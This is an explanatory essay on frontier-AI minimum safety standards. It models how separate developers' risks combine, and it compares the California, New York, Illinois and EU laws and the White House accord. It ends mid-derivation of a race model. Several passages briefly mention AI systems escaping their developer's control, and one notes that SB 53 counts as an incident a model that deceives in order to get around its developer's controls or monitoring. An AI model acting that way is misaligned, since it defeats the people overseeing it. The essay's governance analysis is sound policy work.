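# Minimum safety standards for all AI developers and whether they restrain the least careful one

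## How one careless developer drives the total risk, and what a minimum standard would change

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many researchers, and some of these companies' leaders, think a future model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Developers can guard against this by testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting the trained parameters from theft, and holding back models that fail the tests. They differ in how much of this they do.

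A minimum standard is a legal duty that every developer covered by the law must meet. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted laws that place duties on frontier developers. The case for a common minimum starts from the fact that a catastrophe could begin at any one company and harm everybody, including the customers of its more careful rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as AI regulation, warns that one developer's carelessness "could devastate the entire industry", and expects each company to cut corners while its competitors carry most of the cost. On this view, a company's precautions reduce only the risk from its own work. How much a minimum standard could improve safety depends on how the risks of separate developers combine.

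### How separate risks combine

Suppose that several developers are at work and that developer *i* has a probability p_i of causing a catastrophe over some period, say a year. The world gets through the period only if every developer avoids catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of that happy outcome is the product of the separate chances, (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) and so on, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is

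P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

When the separate risks are small, the joint risk P is slightly less than their sum, but it can be much higher than their average. Ten developers with a 1% risk each have a joint risk of 9.6%.

In the blog post *marginal risk is bs*, machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues against judging a new model only by the danger it adds to what rivals already create. He points out that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, total risk rises by about 10%, though each can call its own contribution small. He suspects that extra rivals also encourage everyone to take more risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes that reaction in an economic model of competing labs. With the paper's illustrative numbers, two labs would each use 11% of their computing power to make models more capable, and three labs would each use 50%.

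The formula assumes independence and equal harm. Equal harm means that one catastrophe counts the same as another, whoever causes it, and that a second adds nothing to the first. If harms differ, a developer with a small chance of causing a far larger disaster may deserve more attention than its p_i alone would justify. The formula also omits disasters that no single developer causes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes how publicly available algorithms, each harmless alone, might combine into a dangerous system for which no one team is solely responsible, and compares the build-up to pollution.

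Each p_i combines more than one kind of risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI development carries several independent catastrophic risks, and that solving technical alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) would remove only one of them. A developer that does excellent alignment work but has poor security can therefore still have a high p_i.

Risk accumulates over time just as it does across developers. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month gives about 11% over a year. This matters for any legal limit set per company. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting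 group, suggests that the US government could hold each company below, for example, 1% existential risk a month, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Three companies at exactly that rate would reach a combined 42% in eighteen months, close to the total of around 40% in the group's own example. The group admits that the number is enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

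### An example with five developers

Suppose five developers have risks of 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 10% over some period. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured such risks. Their combined risk is 14.4%. It would fall to 4.9% if the fifth developer stopped work, but only to 10% if the other four stopped instead.

Cutting any one developer's risk by a percentage point lowers the total risk by nearly the same amount. The reduction is 0.95 points for the fifth developer and 0.86 for any of the first three. The fifth developer stands out because it has ten points of risk to remove, twice as many as the other four combined.

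If a law capped each developer's risk at 2%, the first four would already comply. The fifth would have to cut its risk from 10% to 2%, and the total would fall from 14.4% to 6.8%. If the law did not cover the fifth developer, perhaps because it works in another country, the total would stay at 14.4%, because the other four already complied.

Stricter limits on the companies within reach would make up little of the loss. A 0.5% ceiling on the first four would force three of them to halve their risk and the other to cut its risk by three quarters, yet the total would still be 11.8%. Gan's model of the race gives a comparable result for three identical labs that respond to one another. When one slows to the pace that would suit all three, the other two also slow somewhat, but the industry gets only 27% of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would bring.

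A ceiling can also cover everyone and still do nothing. Set at 10%, it permits exactly what the fifth developer does already.

All these cases assume that the careful developers stay as careful as they were. They might instead treat the legal limit as what society expects of them, and cut safety spending until they reach it. If the first four relax to the permitted 2%, the total is 9.6% when the fifth complies. If the fifth falls outside the law, the total is 17.0%, so the minimum standard leaves the public at greater risk than no law would. With the first four at 2%, the fifth has to come down to about 7.2% before the public is any safer than it was at the start, so a partial improvement by the fifth may not be enough.

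### When failures overlap

Independence is the more doubtful of the two assumptions. The developers use similar technology, so if the danger lies in some unknown property of that technology, their failures will tend to occur together. Krueger compares the situation to coins that all land heads if the first one does. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, cites the related worry that systems that share components may also share weaknesses. Only six of the papers it examined that connect the two fields dealt with correlated failures, collusion between AI systems, or failures of coordination between them.

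For a given set of p_i, the total risk is lower when developers' failures overlap. If the overlap is complete, so that whenever a careful developer fails, every less careful one fails too, the probability of at least one catastrophe is the largest p_i, which is 10% in the example. If failures never coincided, the total would be the sum of the p_i, 15%. Assuming independence gives 14.4%, near the top of that range.

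Inside a single company, by contrast, correlated failures raise the risk, because harm usually requires several layers of protection to fail at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, that happens once in ten billion times. Shared weaknesses can therefore make each developer more dangerous and also make the developers' failures more likely to coincide.

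A reader of Krueger's post objected on different grounds. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system able to kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of aligning it well enough. Suppose also that only the first system determines the outcome, because a well-aligned one would prevent dangerous successors. The chance of disaster is then 89% with three developers and 86% with two, so the third adds less than three points. Krueger accepted that his simple sum overstates the danger when the separate risks are large, but replied that it is more accurate when they are small. Under the reader's assumptions, the developers' risks do average out, with each weighted by that developer's chance of arriving first.

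The table shows the five-developer example under all three rules. For the last column, each developer's percentage is the chance of catastrophe if that developer arrives first, and all five are equally likely to be first.

| Case | Independent failures | Complete overlap | Only the first to arrive counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 14.4% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 2% ceiling, all five comply | 6.8% | 2% | 1.4% |
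| 2% ceiling, fifth outside the law | 14.4% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% ceiling on the first four only | 11.8% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 10% ceiling on all five | 14.4% | 10% | 3.0% |
| First four relax to 2%, fifth complies | 9.6% | 2% | 2.0% |
| First four relax to 2%, fifth outside the law | 17.0% | 10% | 3.6% |

The totals differ a great deal between rules, but no rule reverses the order of the cases, and bringing the fifth developer down to 2% always helps most. The rules also differ in how much harm results when the careful developers relax. With complete overlap there is none, because the fifth developer's failures already include all of theirs. The risk in the last column depends heavily on who is ahead. If the fifth developer has a 50% chance of arriving first and the others share the rest equally, the risk without any standard is 5.6% instead of 3.0%.

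### Weakest-link goods

Economists call the case of complete overlap a weakest-link public good. A public good benefits everybody, whether or not they helped to provide it, and the usual theory takes its amount to be the sum of what people contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew attention to public goods for which only the smallest contribution counts. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to the original article, gives the rule as X = min x_i, where x_i is person *i*'s contribution and X is what everyone gets. Hirshleifer illustrated it with Anarchia, a low-lying island on which each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so building any other dyke higher than the lowest one adds no protection.

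If 1 − p_i measures a developer's contribution to safety, complete overlap of failures is Hirshleifer's weakest-link case. If failures are independent, every developer's care affects total safety, and the least careful developer's affects it slightly more than the others'. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls public goods of this milder type "weaker-link" and treats Hirshleifer's case as the extreme.

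In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks objects that a worried owner on the island could build a dyke around all of his land, including the inland border. This costs more, but he no longer depends on his neighbour. The same objection applies to some harms from AI. A hospital, for example, can strengthen its own network against attackers who use a careless developer's model. It is much harder to see what similar protection would work against an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down, and the weakest-link argument is strongest for these harms.

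Anyone who shirks on a weakest-link good lowers the amount he himself receives, so he has less to gain from leaving the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction in experiments and found that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule. This may give some hope that AI developers would settle on a high level of care without any law.

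Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows why that hope depends on people wanting much the same thing. In his model, people differ in how much they value a reliable system and in what effort costs them. Reliability then settles no higher than the level that suits whoever gains least per unit of effort. It also falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive. Varian's remedy is a legal standard of due care, with anyone who falls short of it liable for the other side's losses if the system fails. If the standard is set at the right level, everyone chooses to meet it and nobody exceeds it, because extra effort costs money and achieves nothing. Stopping at the standard is harmless in a pure weakest-link model, where only the lowest effort matters, but with independent risks it is the same relaxation that raised the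 total risk from 14.4% to 17.0%.

Comparatively careful companies show some signs of adjusting to their rivals. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) finds that OpenAI's policy on severe risks takes account of competition in a way that would make the company more tolerant of releasing dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of developers, calls Anthropic's safety policy comparatively detailed but urges the company to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the policy's third version. Neither case involves a company lowering its standards to a legal minimum, so the relaxation in the example is possible but has not been shown to happen.

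Developers can also offset part of a safety gain by racing faster, even if they don't cut their safety work. In Gan's scenario, raising the share of computing power that every lab must devote to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The probability would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing faster.

### Carelessness and capability

A developer's risk, p_i, is the chance that it can build a system able to cause a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that it would then mishandle that system. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, likewise traces the danger to actors who have both the ability and the incentive to deploy harmful AI. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of reaching the dangerous level during the period, and a 20% chance of mishandling what it builds. Its risk is 10%. A company with much worse habits,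 which would mishandle such a system 80% of the time but has only a 1% chance of getting there, has a risk of 0.8%.

The least careful developer here means the one whose conduct adds most to the total risk of catastrophe. It may not have the worst safety ratings, and it is unlikely to have the weakest models. Another developer can take its place without changing its own behaviour. If chips get cheaper or a rival publishes its methods, and the second company's chance of reaching the dangerous level rises to 20% as a result, its risk becomes 16%, which is higher than the first company's.

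*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that we cannot rely on careless companies being too incompetent to reach that level, because cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and remained a giant of its industry. Boeing also remained a giant after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people and investigators traced them to a system whose flaws managers had known about and played down. xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, the same month its chatbot was identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. Three cases cannot show that carelessness helps companies on average, but they do show that the market may leave a careless company in the lead for years.

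The same website says that even the more cautious AI companies are reckless. If that is right, the five-developer example understates their risk. If the first four developers each carry a risk of 8% and the fifth stays at 10%, the total is 35.5%. A ceiling of 8% would bring the fifth down to the level of the others but lower the total by only 1.4 percentage points. So a standard modelled on the practice of the better companies is worth having only if their practice is good.

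### Four conditions for a lower total

In the example, most of the benefit of a ceiling comes from changing what the fifth developer does. To have that effect, the standard must first apply to the least careful developer. Whether it does depends on the law's thresholds for size or computing power and on its territorial limits.

The standard must also require more care than that developer already takes, so a ceiling on risk must be below the developer's present risk. A standard is binding only if it makes at least one developer more careful than it would otherwise be. The 10% ceiling did not meet this condition. A negotiated standard can easily fail to meet it too, because the companies that would have to change most have the most reason to argue for a lenient standard.

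Someone must be able to check compliance with a minimum standard, but a regulator cannot measure a developer's p_i directly. Gan notes that a ceiling on hazard requires outsiders to assess the hazard itself, whereas a rule on computing power requires them only to see how a company uses its chips. The AI Futures Project would give several independent assessors the same access as an employee and take a weighted average of their estimates, though it expects companies to press the assessors to find little risk. Legislators have mostly avoided having to measure risk by requiring documents and precautions instead. Breaches of these requirements are easier to see, but companies can still cheat, as Volkswagen did on official emissions tests.

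Finally, the duty must be hard to avoid. A developer that can lawfully avoid the rule without changing its risky conduct, for instance by staying just under a threshold, is in the same position as one the law never covered.

Failure on any one of these points leaves the fifth developer at or near 10%. How sure a legislator needs to be about all four points depends on what the other companies do. If they keep to their present level of care, even a standard that is unlikely to succeed lowers the expected risk. If they relax to the permitted 2%, the standard in this example raises the expected risk unless there is at least a 35% chance that the fifth developer actually comes down to 2%.

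## The laws in force: whom they name and what they require

California's main law on frontier developers took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and its regulator has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Each law's thresholds and territory determine which developers it covers.

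The three state laws are similar. The Illinois act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law came first, and the others are easiest to understand as variations on it.

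### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts an existing model). A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations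 is therefore below the threshold, but it becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $100 million a year would have to publish a short report with each new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It could not punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. But it would not need a safety framework, and the state could not fine it for breaking these rules, because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. An employee could still sue it for retaliation.

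The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The "single incident" wording leaves out harm that builds up gradually from many systems, such as the pollution-like danger that *ARCHES* describes. The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

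A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The statute does not specify how dangerous a model may be before the company must hold it back, or how good the security must be. Each company decides both for itself, and its decisions then become enforceable against it. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute does not forbid changes that weaken the framework.

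Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For the start-up above, the report contains little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

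The transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to others. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. These summaries are confidential, so the public learns less about a model used only inside the company than about one available to others.

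A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow in places. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model used it to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

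Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty against a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, hides an incident, misleads the public or breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

The thresholds may change, because from 1 January 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The legislature chose to spare smaller companies and models behind the frontier the burden for now, but it wrote in the act that they may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

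### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds under an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in 2026. A company that only hosts, licenses or builds on other people's models is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). As in California, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report, and large ones must also publish their safety protocols.

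New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Pozza and colleagues also point to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, which could let the state add detail to the duties without a new statute.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the limits were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. A developer that fails to file a required disclosure faces a further $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

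Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Penalties have the same limits as New York's, and private citizens cannot sue under the act.

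From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts for officials. The company must also pay its share of the scheme's running costs. The filing requirement resembles a licence, but the agency has no safety test to apply before it accepts the statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

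The duty to have a safety framework follows on 1 January 2028, along with an annual independent audit, the provision that sets Illinois apart. A company that crosses the thresholds after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers use the interval to fit the Illinois requirements into any compliance programmes they already have for the other two states.

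The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety and can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

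Auditors check whether a company meets the act's own requirements, chiefly that it has a framework covering the ten subjects and follows it. A company that kept every promise in a very permissive framework would pass. The audit makes it harder to publish a good framework and ignore it, but it doesn't address frameworks that promise too little.

### California's two audit laws of 2026

Newsom signed two further bills on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognition by 1 January 2028, covering matters such as technical competence and conflicts of interest. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations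 or undergo an audit as a condition of working in California. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company that expects lawsuits might pay for an audit for that reason alone.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or carry out the AI audits the law covers. Auditors must be independent of the companies they examine and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

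Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, regards the two bills as infrastructure for future audit requirements, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). Illinois is currently the only state that imposes an audit requirement on frontier developers.

### The European Union's two levels of duty

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever it is based and whatever its revenue. Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation for the regulator, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

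That class consists of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less dangerous than its training compute would indicate, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the class if its capabilities or reach justify it. The state laws have no equivalent of either procedure. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would fall under the EU's strictest rules but would not count as a frontier model in California.

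Article 55 adds conduct duties for this class. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. California requires a company to publish its approach to securing unreleased weights and then follow it, whereas the EU requires an adequate level of cybersecurity, and the Commission can dispute that a company's measures are adequate.

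The Code of Practice is meant to make such general wording usable. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary document, written by independent experts, with three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. A company that signs can follow the code to show that it complies with the act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it showed compliance in other ways. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. The act directs the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

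A provider has the same duties whether or not it signs. A provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the same articles, and it faces the same maximum fine.

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and France's Mistral AI, along with many smaller firms to which the safety chapter may never apply. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

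The duties in both articles took effect on 2 August 2025 for models that entered the market on or after that date. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that released one model in July 2025 and its successor in September therefore had to comply immediately for the successor, but has until the 2027 deadline for the older model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Neither California's SB 53 nor the Illinois act gives state officials a comparable power over a dangerous model.

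### The laws side by side

In the table, "frontier" means more than 10^26 operations of training compute, and "large" means more than $500 million in annual revenue as well.

| Law | Who is covered | What is required | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties only for large ones | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days (24 hours if danger is imminent), quarterly summaries on internal use | Attorney General | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
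| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with models in New York; most duties only for large ones | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 72 hours, disclosure filing | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services makes rules | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; most duties only for large ones | As in California, but incident reports in 72 hours, plus a disclosure statement and an annual independent audit | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for the disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day for not filing | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
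| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state recognition | Recognised auditors report yearly on their methods and independence; no duty for developers | Government Operations Agency | Loss of recognition | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration, independence, signed audit reports | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Registration duty from 1 January 2029 |
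| EU AI Act, Article 53 | All providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documentation, information for businesses that use the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Article 53 duties plus evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | European Commission | As for Article 53 | As for Article 53 |

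### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

Congress could override the state laws, because a valid federal statute takes precedence over conflicting state law. This is called pre-emption, and SB 53 has a clause that recognises it. Congress has so far been wary of pre-empting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December congressional leaders left pre-emption out of the annual defence bill.

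President Donald Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that sought to limit state AI laws and directed his advisers to draft a federal framework for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. A lawsuit succeeds only if a court finds that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, and a state can choose to forgo the money.

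The order has not stopped the states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois and California added their audit laws in 2026. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents SB 53 as filling a gap left by the absence of federal action. McNerney justified California's laws in a similar way a year later, saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to take the lead on assessing AI's risks.

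The effect of pre-emption on safety depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal act with duties at least as strict would extend them to the whole country. An act that only barred the states from regulating would leave the United States without any minimum standard of this kind, and only the EU's rules would remain from the table. California and Illinois have prepared for a strict federal rule. California's emergency office may let developers follow an equivalent federal scheme for incident reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal scheme in place of its entire act, but only if that scheme also required independent audits. MLex reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the audit laws in Illinois and California while preferring federal standards, and that an executive order of June 2026 promised a federal system for assessing models, which would also be voluntary.

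On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that skips the external audit only breaks a promise. From 2028, a large frontier developer that skips the audit required by Illinois risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

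## The case for one standard for every developer

Supporters of a minimum standard usually begin with an argument about competition. A company that spends three extra months testing a model bears the cost of the delay, and a rival that skips the tests can take its customers in the meantime. If the law makes both companies run the tests, both have to wait, and neither loses customers to the other by testing.

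*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a "race to the bottom" in which labs sacrifice safety for the next product. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that competition is already weakening companies' voluntary safety policies. It attributes this to a failure of coordination rather than a lack of goodwill, and proposes outside standards, independent audits and authority to block a release.

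Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, give the fullest version of the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. These pressures are weaker in AI.

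### A payoff table for two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose between taking care and cutting corners. The table shows each developer's expected gain in invented units, with A's first. The sanction for cutting corners is a penalty of 4 units.

| Choices | No sanction | Sanction on both | Sanction on A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| A takes care, B cuts corners | 1, 10 | 1, 6 | 1, 10 |
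| A cuts corners, B takes care | 10, 1 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Both cut corners | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |

Without a sanction, A does better by cutting corners whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if B is careful, and 4 instead of 1 if B is not. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 4, though each would get 8 if both were careful. If both face a sanction for cutting corners, A does better by taking care. It gets 8 instead of 6 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B is not.

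The last column shows why supporters want the duty to apply to everyone. B has no reason to change and still cuts corners. A's best reply is to take care, which leaves it with 1 while B gets 10, so A is worse off than it would be with no law.

The sanction must exceed what a company gains by cutting corners, which here is 2 if the other company is careful and 3 if it is not. A sanction between those numbers works only if the companies trust each other. Askell and colleagues write the condition for taking care as

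p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is the probability that the other company takes care, a and b are the payoffs from taking care when the other does and doesn't, and c and d are the corresponding payoffs from cutting corners. With a sanction of 2.5, A takes care only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Above 3, A's opinion of B no longer matters.

These are expected sanctions, so if a company has only a one-in-four chance of being punished, the penalty must be 12 to have the same effect as a certain penalty of 3. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a penalty much harsher than a fine. Governments could stop a company that refuses oversight from assembling the chips it needs for a frontier model. Belfield expects compliance to cost only a small fraction of what development does, and to affect only a few companies.

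Companies could also try to reach the better outcome without a law, by regulating themselves. Among industries that have done so, the American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose meaningful sanctions.

In this analysis, a common minimum lowers the risk if the law can distinguish care from cutting corners, and if what it counts as care makes models safer. The paper acknowledges that the choice is rarely so clear, since companies can take more or less care and some may neglect safety without realising it. The threat of a sanction gives those companies little guidance. The paper also assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first. Where latecomers do just as well, companies have less reason to rush and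 a law has less to correct. And since AI companies can relocate fairly easily, a national rule may lead to the outcome in the last column of the table.

### A race with one winner

The payoff table assumes that developers are tempted to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives that temptation from a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

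A successful system is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is called enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium (the point at which no team gains by changing its choice alone) is

s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

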